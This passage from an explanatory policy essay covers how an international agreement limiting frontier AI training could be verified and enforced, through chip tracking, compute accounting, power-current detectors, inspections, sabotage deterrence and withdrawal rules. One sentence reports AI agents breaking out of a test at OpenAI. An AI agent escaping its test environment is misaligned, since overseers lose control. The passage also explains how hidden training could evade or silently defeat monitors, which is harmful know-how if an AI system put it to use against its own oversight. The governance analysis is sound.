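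Finding the chips that nobody declares is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, cite Epoch AI's estimates that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Ten thousand of these, if they were as fast as an H100, would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in MIRI's draft in less than three days.

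New chips are easier to track than existing ones. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track each one from the factory to a declared data center. If they could do this reliably, they would mainly have to search for hidden chips made before the agreement. That is a good reason to start a register before negotiating a limit, since each year without a register adds millions of chips that inspectors will later have to find.

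A chip could also help prove its own location. It would answer signals from servers in known places, and the delay would show the farthest it could be from each server. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent, the chip must be less than 1,500 kilometers away, because nothing travels faster than light. The reply is trustworthy only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that chips with strong enough protection are at least two years away. A separate secure processor, which technicians could add to existing chips, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

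An inspectorate that relies on people and cameras would probably cost little by the AI industry's standards. For comparison, the IAEA spends roughly €150 million a year on nuclear verification. An AI inspectorate might cost more per site, because Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have continuous access to chips at first.

### Confirming what the chips were used for

Inspectors would check how a data center had used its counted chips by comparing the work it reports with the total the chips could have done. Baker and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. For example, ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The operator declares which jobs used those hours, and inspectors confirm as many of the jobs as they can.

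The unexplained part has to be very small. If inspectors confirmed 97 percent of the hours, the other 3 percent could still provide about 3 × 10²³ FLOP a month, about 30 times the level at which MIRI's draft requires permission. In a data center with 100,000 chips, 3 percent would exceed the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP ban threshold in about ten days. Baker and colleagues therefore consider measurements from outside the chip most useful where fairly large errors are acceptable.

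An inspector can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves snapshots of the model during training. The inspector picks a random segment between two consecutive snapshots, repeats it using the declared data and code, and checks that the result is about the same. If 1 percent of the segments were false, repeating 300 would reveal the problem about 95 percent of the time. For a run with 30,000 segments, this would take 1 percent of the original computation. But researchers still need to make the test reliable against records designed to pass it falsely.

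Another approach is to have the chip record its own work. A feature called *secure boot* lets a chip start only with approved software, which could then sign a record of the code and data behind each model. This gives the most direct evidence, but it depends on the chip being secure. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's related security technologies in 2024. Many chip flaws also cannot be repaired after manufacture.

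Separate devices avoid some of these problems because their makers can keep them simple and both governments can examine them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would get raw evidence of what the chips did but would still have to work out whether it was allowed.

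The electric current a chip draws may also show whether it is doing the work its operator declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. A program trained to recognize the current pattern of declared work flagged anything different. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

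This is a promising result for a prototype, but Kimpson tested only one chip with a small model, and did not test an operator who adapted to the detector. The method also depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. An incomplete recording may cause constant false alarms, which inspectors would notice, but if someone has tampered with the recording, the program can miss hidden training with no visible sign of failure.

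If 100,000 chips each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour, so they would need to look for patterns across many chips before questioning anyone.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods for overseeing AI and finds that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Cloud companies already keep records of who uses their chips, and meters can already show roughly how much power a data center draws. Counting operations reliably inside a chip still requires research. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years to reach widespread use. If the work started in January 2027, chips that can do this would be common between mid-2032 and early 2035.

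Waiting for new chips could also be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. External sensors would be cheaper, but precise measurement might require one for every chip. At an assumed $100 each, sensors for 20.2 million chips would cost about $2 billion before installation. By comparison, Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 research grants for one family of verification devices, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work.

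Governments that wanted an agreement sooner could accept more inspectors and give up some uses of their chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A slow connection can carry a model's answers to its users but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. They think engineers could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. If this still left too much doubt, the operator could switch the chips off and inspectors could check that they stayed off. A complete halt would be simpler to verify than a rule that allows some training, because it is much easier to prove that a chip is off than that it is doing only permitted work.

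### Looking for undeclared sites

In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and reported nothing wrong. Iraq was running a secret weapons program at the same time, partly at the same complex, and the inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places.

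AI inspectors would face the same problem. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide them. Such sites need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of their size. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings and are much harder to detect. Deliberately concealed sites might escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

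The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, a strict cap could not rely on satellites with a limit that high, since a thousand H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Electricity records can narrow the search, but many factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power day and night. Inspectors would also need utilities to help them get the records, and in China most utilities are state-owned.

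People who work on a project may be a better source of evidence about violations. Baker and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting many of the people who built or maintained the data centers. If each of 200 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be about 18 percent. A state could therefore reduce the risk of being reported by keeping a project small and watching its staff, and a small project would be easier to run if AI did more of the work.

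Whistleblowers need a safe way to report and a reason to take the risk. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points to a US financial program that pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. It also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. An agreement between the United States and China would have to specify whether a Chinese engineer could legally report to American inspectors, and few governments would easily accept letting their citizens do so.

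National intelligence agencies would look for secret projects with or without an agreement. Arms treaties from 1972 onward have helped them by forbidding parties to interfere with each other's satellites and similar means of observation. But agencies can rarely publish their best evidence, so other countries may have to take an accusation on trust.

### Watching restricted research

Research is harder to watch than training because much of it needs little equipment. Scher cites a study of the methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, in which around half of the new methods took computing power equal to fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. He knows of no way to reliably find every group of chips that small. But many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers working in secret would eventually want more chips, which would make them easier to notice.

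Scher lists 28 ways to become more confident that nobody is doing forbidden research. States could fairly quickly start holding interviews, running whistleblower programs and collecting signed statements from several employees. Inspectors could also work full-time inside leading companies, as US nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Scher estimates that there are tens of thousands of relevant researchers, so monitoring them would be a large but manageable task.

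Automated code review needs more development. An AI system would read a company's code, and inspectors would see only whether it had found a possible violation. The inspectors would have to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that the AI system was competent and hard to fool.

Reviewing large training runs might be more useful. It wouldn't stop a secret team from discovering a better method in a small laboratory, but the team couldn't use that method in a monitored data center without giving inspectors a chance to see it.

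Scher informally estimates that a legal ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, since most companies and people obey the law. This estimate is speculative, and it hardly applies to a project that a government itself had ordered. Software that monitors researchers for violations could also help a government suppress criticism or legitimate science.

| Step | What it can show | Usable in 2026 | Still in development | Main cost |
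|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | What each party admits to having | Registers and company records | Chips that prove their own location | Disclosing sites and owners |
| Count the chips | Whether the declaration is accurate | Inspectors, sampling and cameras | Secure identification that works remotely | Staff and continuous access |
| Confirm their use | Whether the reported work explains the computing capacity | Inspectors, company records and switching chips off | Secure chips, data recorders, current sensors and reliable repetition of training | Billions of dollars for equipment, and a risk to secrets |
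| Find undeclared sites | Whether declarations leave anything out | Satellites, intelligence and whistleblowers | Better detection of small sites | Intelligence work and protection for informants |
| Watch research | Whether known teams are developing forbidden methods | Interviews, auditors and signed statements | Dependable automated review | Privacy and academic freedom |

### Inspections that reveal too much

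Continuous access would make cheating harder, but it could also help a rival. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this tradeoff is the main obstacle to arms control. If a party can't reassure the others without revealing so much that it endangers itself, no agreement is possible, even if everyone would prefer fewer weapons.

They test the argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the 1990s, UN inspectors had to search Iraqi security sites because Iraq might have hidden weapons records there. Information about those sites could also help anyone who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on his security forces. Iraq therefore had a reason to obstruct inspectors even when it had few weapons left to hide.

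An AI agreement may still be possible, because some checks reveal much less than others. Counting chips shows little about how a company trains its models, while checking what the chips did could expose the model, the training data and the methods. A government that believes the other side could gain enormously by cheating will also demand more intrusive checks, just when the other side has the most valuable secrets to protect.

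The 1987 missile treaty is a modest precedent. The United States stationed inspectors outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They could examine large vehicles as they left but had no general right to enter the factory. Inspectors could likewise watch a data center's exits for chips being removed, without reading any data stored inside.

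For more sensitive checks, Baker and colleagues suggest a computing site that both sides help secure. The inspecting country supplies and protects the machines, while the inspected country controls what leaves the building. Data and code go in, and only a short answer comes out, such as whether the model passed a test. A related chip feature, *confidential computing*, lets an agreed program use encrypted data that neither side can see. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

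Ten thousand pass-or-fail answers contain 10,000 bits of information, while a model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters contains 1.6 trillion, so inspectors couldn't steal the model this way. They might still learn something valuable, because an important training method can be simple enough to describe in a few sentences. Human inspectors can't forget what they see, so Baker and colleagues suggest that AI auditors might eventually do this work, since operators could erase their memory afterward.

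The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a similar idea for nuclear warheads from 1996 to 2002. Their equipment measured the plutonium in a sealed container and showed a red or green light, which kept the warhead's design secret. The prototypes worked, but governments never used them to verify a treaty. With AI devices, each country would also have to trust hardware that the other might have altered. Baker and colleagues recommend using simple, open designs and taking apart a random sample of the devices.

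### The biological and chemical weapons conventions

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how hard it can be to tell whether countries are complying with a ban without inspections. It entered into force in 1975, shortly after the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that did much of the country's secret biological weapons work. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several American scientists found this plausible. Under the convention, a suspicious government could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

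Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, finally exposed much of the program when he defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the program was for weapons, although their hosts denied it. The visits suggest that even limited inspections might have uncovered a good deal earlier, though Pasechnik had already told these visitors what to look for.

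The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took the opposite approach. Its parties declare their chemical weapons and certain industrial plants, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit them. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stocks, more than 72,000 metric tons. The organization has about 500 staff, so checking an entire industry doesn't require a huge bureaucracy.

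The convention also lets any party request an inspection of any site in another, which cannot refuse. The inspected party can cover sensitive equipment, remove papers and log off computers, as long as it makes a reasonable effort to answer the concern. This is a practical compromise between transparency and security, but no state has ever requested such an inspection. The inspected party can also delay access for up to four and a half days after the inspectors reach the country. A chemical plant is hard to clean in that time, but an operator can erase a computer file in seconds, so inspectors checking AI would need monitoring that was already in place.

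Inspections have not prevented every violation. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals, but investigators later concluded that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. Months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with a nerve agent, and Britain blamed the Russian state. In both cases, inspectors had confirmed that the government destroyed the stocks it declared, but they could not show that it had declared everything.

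Many governments no longer wanted chemical weapons by 1993, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of inspections. Large AI training runs are more like chemical stockpiles, which take up space and leave records. Algorithm research is more like biology, where a small laboratory can use the same equipment for legitimate or forbidden work. Negotiators could reasonably expect good evidence about training but much weaker evidence about research.

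### AI agents built to obey treaties

As AI systems do more of the research, they might help enforce the rules. Scher and Thiergart suggest designing them to follow agreed principles, including refusing to violate international agreements. An agent designed this way would decline to start a forbidden training run even if its owner ordered it to. Baker and colleagues add that such agents could report the attempt, which would partly make up for the loss of human whistleblowers as automation replaces staff.

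Scher and Thiergart think this is probably feasible for current systems with a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones. The parties would be negotiating the agreement because they lack a kind of control over AI, and the agreement would then rely on that control. In July, agents broke out of a test at OpenAI, which is a reason for caution even about current systems.

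The other side would also have to check that every relevant agent had the restriction and that nobody had removed it. This is the same problem as confirming what a data center's chips are doing, and a secret project could use agents without the restriction. Agents would need to interpret the treaty, too. If Washington and Beijing disagreed about whether an experiment counted as training, their agents might also disagree, or follow whichever interpretation their developers had taught them.

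The proposal seems most useful inside companies that inspectors already monitor. A company that wanted to break the rules would have to ask someone to remove the restriction, and that person might report the request. This would add another chance of detection at a fairly low cost, but the parties would be unwise to drop another check because of it.

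## Responding to violations, withdrawal and expiry

A government that discovers another party's secret training run has to act before the cheater gains a decisive advantage. The time it has to do so is the response window. With a year, it can negotiate and impose sanctions first, but with only a few weeks, it can do little except restart its own program or try to disable the cheater's.

### How the response window shrinks

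The economist Li Gan has modeled how this window could change during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a leading country and a follower that have both stopped improving their models, and asks how fast the follower could catch up if it secretly started again. It would advance through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader already knows:

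follower's progress per month = a + k × G

Here a is the progress from its own research, G is the gap between the two countries, and k is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion slows as the gap narrows because the follower has less left to learn from the leader. If a stayed constant, catching up with a paused leader would take:

months to catch up = (1/k) × ln(1 + kG/a)

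Suppose the gap is 100 points, the follower gains 3.4 points a month from its own research, and diffusion closes the remaining gap at a rate (k) of 13.2 percent a month. The follower initially gains 16.6 points a month, which would close the gap in six months. But diffusion slows as the gap shrinks, so the follower needs about 12 months. A leader that pauses is therefore safer at first than its six-month lead suggests.

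Gan's full model also includes growth in computing power, which doubles every six months as companies keep installing chips during the pause. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret project that starts two years into the pause would have four times the research capacity of one that starts on the first day.

In the main example, the follower is six months behind and diffusion supplies 81 percent of its early progress. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, even though both countries comply and the gap between their models stays the same. Inspectors who took ten months to find a secret project would be in time if it began at the start of the pause, but too late if it began a year later.

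### How long the example agreement lasts

Gan then works out when both governments would rather keep the agreement than cheat or refuse to join. In the example, each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A government that advances secretly gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, while one that keeps pausing as the other advances gets only 0.6. A government that discovered a violation would therefore restart its own program, and both would get 1.0.

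Cheating stops paying once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent. If monitoring uncovers a secret project at an average rate of m per month, the chance of finding it within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). To reach 32 percent, the parties need:

m ≥ 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, which costs each government 27 × m. Pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each government than racing, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Monitoring can prevent cheating at a cost both governments will accept only while the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to either side.

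The last month in which cooperation still works depends heavily on what monitoring costs and how long a government takes to restart its program.

| Cost of monitoring | Shortest workable window | Last workable month, immediate restart | Last workable month, restart takes two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the main example | 3.45 months | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Main example | 6.89 months | 18.9 | 10.9 |
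| Double | 13.79 months | Never | Never |

The planned pause lasts 36 months. After 31.8 months, too little time remains for a secret project to catch up before everyone restarts.

An agreement is harder to sustain between countries that are more alike. A follower that had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At the monitoring price in the main example, the two countries could never start an agreement. At half that price they could start one, but Gan's formula implies that it would last only about five months.

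China's total compute capacity is about a fifth of the US level. If the same ratio held for research compute, a version of the formula that leaves out diffusion would give an initial window of 8.7 months and an agreement that works for about five months. Diffusion would shorten both. The calculation is rough because nobody outside the companies knows how much of their compute goes to research.

### How much weight the model can bear

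All of these dates depend on numbers that Gan chose as illustrations. He says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. The working paper is also new, so other researchers have had little time to test it. Treaty drafters shouldn't take 18.9 months as an estimate of how long a pause can last. The more general result, that the window shrinks while compute grows, holds in every variant he reports that has a window.

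The model also treats the follower's overtaking of the frozen leader as a decisive loss for the leader, which may be wrong. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months and then restarts still reaches the final level of AI first, because its research is so much faster. To make the loss decisive, the follower would need to use its temporary lead for something like a crippling cyberattack.

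Deterrence in this model also leaves a large risk if a government cheats anyway. With a 32 percent chance of timely discovery, a secret project would succeed 68 percent of the time. Governments that fear superintelligence would presumably want to reduce that to 10 percent, but to do so at the start of the pause, the two countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as either is willing to pay for.

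Fear of a race can make the threat to restart development less believable. The main example assumes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race. The scenario behind the model's other figures assumes 80 percent, which is high enough that the leading country would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by racing. Its threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, with a 28 percent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but pausing brings so little benefit that the agreement fails almost immediately. A threat to resume development may therefore be a poor basis for an agreement among governments that are very frightened of AI.

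Negotiators could make cooperation last longer in several ways. If both countries did the same amount of safety research and verified it, the pause would become more valuable to each, and in the example cooperation would last until month 25.5. Gan also suggests requiring faster detection as the pause goes on, or scheduling an earlier restart. The most direct remedy would be to limit new computing power, as Plan A proposes, because the follower's catch-up time falls only if its research capacity grows.

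### Choosing a response

The parties would normally begin with consultation. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any party can raise a concern, and the accused country must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which the draft uses as its model, allows ten days. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the draft's Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend stronger measures.

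This procedure has a serious gap because the United States and China can each block the council, and neither is likely to vote that it has broken the agreement itself. The procedure would therefore work best against countries that matter less. The draft partly makes up for this by letting any party take "protective actions" alone when it has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The council reviews the action afterward.

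| Response | Who decides | Speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Any party can start it | Days | A cheater can use it to gain time |
| More monitoring or loss of chips | The agreement's council | Weeks, if the council agrees | An accused council member can block it |
| Sanctions | Each government, or the UN Security Council | Often years before they change a policy | The cheater already has its chips |
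| Resumed development | Each government | Days to restart, months to regain a lead | It brings back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent |
| Sabotage or force | Each government | Hours to months, depending on preparation | It could start a war |

General treaty law also lets a state suspend or end a two-state treaty if the other state seriously breaches it (Vienna Convention, Article 60). But under Article 65, the injured state must give notice and wait at least three months, except in cases of "special urgency". Three months would use up nearly half of the shortest workable window in Gan's main example, so an AI agreement should set its own, shorter deadline.

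Force is the hardest response to reconcile with international law. Scher and colleagues base it on the right of self-defense in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". A training run isn't an armed attack, and most governments don't accept a right to strike first against a distant threat. To limit the danger, the draft requires governments to try measures such as sanctions first, except in emergencies. An attacker must publish its reasons, aim only at the AI project, and stop once the threat has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these terms. A nuclear power seems unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its data centers.

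Scher and colleagues mention a technical response that might avoid this problem: chips with locks that need regular approval from several governments to keep working. If one country cheated, the others could withhold approval, and its chips would stop within days without directly harming anyone. But each country would have to give its rival the power to shut down much of its economy, and trust the rival never to use that power in a dispute over tariffs or Taiwan.

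### The Iran deal's snapback clause

The best-known attempt to get around a blocked council is the snapback procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The UN Security Council lifted its sanctions as part of the deal, and the Western governments wanted a way to restore them that Russia and China couldn't veto. Under snapback, a participant that accused Iran of a serious violation first had to go through up to 35 days of consultation. It could then notify the Security Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a single Western power could bring the sanctions back.

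The deal's limits also gave the other governments time to act. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. The snapback procedure took at most 65 days, well within that time.

After Iran began exceeding the limits, Britain, France and Germany started the consultation procedure in January 2020 but did not take the matter to the Security Council. Iran had said it would stop keeping its commitments if sanctions returned, so using the clause would probably have ended what was left of the deal. The United States tried to use the clause in August 2020, but 13 of the council's 15 members objected, mostly because the United States had already left the deal.

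By early 2023 American officials thought Iran could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about 12 days. The three European governments did not trigger snapback until August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites and two months before the clause was due to expire. The vote to keep the sanctions lifted failed, and they returned in late September. The procedure worked as intended, except that Russia and China refused to recognize the result.

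The clause removed the problem of the veto, but governments were still reluctant to invoke it. It gave them a single large penalty, and they waited six years for a moment that justified using it. An AI agreement could instead attach smaller penalties to smaller violations, such as automatically suspending chip deliveries when a party misses an inspection deadline. The penalty would then take effect unless governments decided to stop it. Large UN sanctions would also be far harder to carry out against the United States or China than against Iran, because nearly every other country depends on trade with both.

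### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on the threat of sabotage without waiting for a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain control of the world through it. They argue that this threat would discourage each government from trying. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and say it already describes the situation between the leading powers.

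A state could spy on a rival's project, secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data center's power or cooling systems over the internet or, as a last resort, bomb the building. "Superintelligence Strategy" recommends making these steps clear in advance, so that a rival doesn't mistake limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centers away from cities.

This has an advantage over a treaty because it needs no signatures and no inspectors approved by the other side. But progress in AI is harder to detect than a nuclear attack, since it is gradual and mostly happens inside companies. A government that doesn't know how close its rival is might act too late, or attack a project that was years from success. Without an agreed limit, it also couldn't tell its rival which training run would trigger an attack.

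Sabotage may also achieve too little. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer program reportedly made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Iran replaced the damaged machines and kept enriching. An AI developer could recover faster if it had copies of its model and code elsewhere and could rent other chips. A rival might need to attack repeatedly, and the developer would learn from each attack how to protect itself.

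The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest when a government has to decide whether to act. A nuclear power can wait to be attacked before it retaliates, but under the sabotage doctrine a government has to strike first, in peacetime, at a country that may have nuclear weapons, so its rival may doubt that it will dare to. Gan also cites Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that technological advances can make deterrence temporary. A country whose AI had become very good at cyberdefense might no longer need to fear sabotage, just when its rivals most wanted to stop it.

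Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that governments will consider sabotage whether or not a treaty exists, but the threat of sabotage would be safer as part of an agreement. With a compute cap, everyone would know what was forbidden, and inspections would reduce the chance of attacking the wrong project. Sabotage would then be a last resort against a known violation, and governments wouldn't have to guess each other's intentions.

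### Leaving an agreement

A country may also withdraw openly. The Vienna Convention allows this if the treaty provides for it or all the other parties consent. If the treaty is silent, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 adds a narrow exception for an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the agreement's members.

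Most arms treaties let a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". The party judges this for itself, so the clause mainly requires it to give notice and a reason. The United States gave six months' notice before leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal with one day left. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it had to wait only one more day. Many governments still don't accept that North Korea left legally, but the dispute didn't prevent it from testing a nuclear bomb in 2006.

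Scher and colleagues try to make leaving an AI agreement much harder. Their draft requires a year's notice, during which the departing country must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making machines. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the others may still use force against it. A government that wants to leave therefore has a reason to cheat, because it would lose much of its country's AI industry by leaving legally but keep its chips if it stopped complying without notice.

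Finke proposes a shorter notice period of four months. He imagines a country outside the agreement that has acquired enough chips to train at the agreed limit and has started building a data center for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so the members would have time to leave and stay ahead. Four months is sensible for a member worried about an outsider, but it may be too little time to prepare for a rival member's departure. A compromise would be to allow four months only when an independent body confirms that an outsider is catching up, and to require a year otherwise.

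### Deciding when the limits should end

Withdrawal clauses deal with dissatisfied countries, but limits on AI might also end because they have succeeded. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. Some have an expiry date, but Finke found none with conditions for ending the whole treaty, such as a particular danger having passed. Most didn't need such conditions because, for example, nobody expects biological weapons to become safe. AI is different because most supporters of a halt hope that developers will eventually learn how to build more powerful systems safely.

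Finke compares several possible conditions for ending the limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence about more powerful systems, and someone who wanted the limits to stay could deliberately cause an accident. Progress in safety research would be the most accurate test, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough, and governments may not want to let them decide.

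Finke therefore recommends imposing the limits immediately and postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The ozone treaties also developed in stages, with a general convention in 1985 and binding limits only two years later. Finke would have the AI limits apply from the first day because the technology moves much faster.

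A fixed term makes it easier for a skeptical government to join, since the agreement won't bind it forever. But it also rewards delay, because a government that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse the extension, and then be free to start. Five years is also more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. An agreement of that length would need a limit on new computing power, much cheaper monitoring, or both.

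### What remained after New START expired

The United States and Russia have twice let a nuclear arms treaty expire without a replacement in force. START I entered into force in 1994 and expired in December 2009, at the end of its 15-year term. The two governments were already negotiating a successor and said they would continue to act in the spirit of START I. Inspections stopped for more than a year and resumed soon after the successor, New START, entered into force in February 2011.

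New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and allowed each country up to 18 inspections of the other a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty had a ten-year term and could be extended once, by up to five years, which the two governments did in 2021. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to stay within the limits. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the United States also kept to them while taking some countermeasures. *After New START* (2026) reports that, according to US officials, Russia remained below the limits until the treaty expired.

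In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that the two sides had discussed an informal six-month arrangement, which Russia confirmed but American officials did not. Trump said he wanted a better treaty. His officials wanted it to address China's growing arsenal too, but China refused to join disarmament talks.

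Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is a one-sided political commitment that either government can end with a single decision. By mid-November the two countries still had no replacement treaty. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi and Putin had agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, which is a much weaker promise than a limit on warheads.

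The limits outlasted the inspections by several years, probably because neither country was in a hurry to exceed them and each could still count many of the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite. But each now knows less about the other. The Nuclear Threat Initiative says they also lost their exchange of data and the commission in which they discussed problems. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told the Senate that Russia could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles if the United States began to expand its own deployed force.

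An expired AI limit would probably fare worse, because satellites can't show what a data center is training. Negotiators could reduce this risk by having the monitoring end later than the limit. If declarations and inspections continued for a year after the limit expired, each government could check whether the other had started a large training run before deciding whether to start one itself.

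## Getting a text through negotiation and ratification

The clauses described so far exist only in drafts. Governments would have to agree on them word by word, and most would then need approval at home. In recent talks on AI and human rights, autonomous weapons, and pandemics, governments ended up with texts much weaker than their ambitious initial aims.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

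In December 2021, an expert committee of the Council of Europe recommended a binding treaty that would cover AI in companies as well as in public bodies. Negotiations began the next year among the Council's 46 members, the European Union and 11 other states. The 11 included the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to the website of Alain Berset, the Council's secretary general.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover companies. The United States wanted the treaty to bind public bodies and leave each government to decide whether to include companies. The European Commission wanted companies covered, as they are under the EU's own AI Act. The United States had no vote in the Council, but the other negotiators wanted its signature, so it got much of what it asked for.

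Under the compromise in Article 3, a party must apply the convention's rules to public authorities and to companies working on their behalf. For all other companies, it only has to address the risks in a way that fits the convention's aims. It can apply the same rules to them or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its choice later. A government could probably argue that its existing laws were appropriate measures, leaving the companies that train frontier models for sale with no new duties.

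Article 3 also exempts activities that protect national security and leaves out national defense entirely. Research on systems that aren't yet available for use is exempt too, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The research exemption is the largest gap for anyone worried about losing control of AI, because training happens before release. The EU's AI Act has similar exemptions, so the United States was not alone in wanting them.

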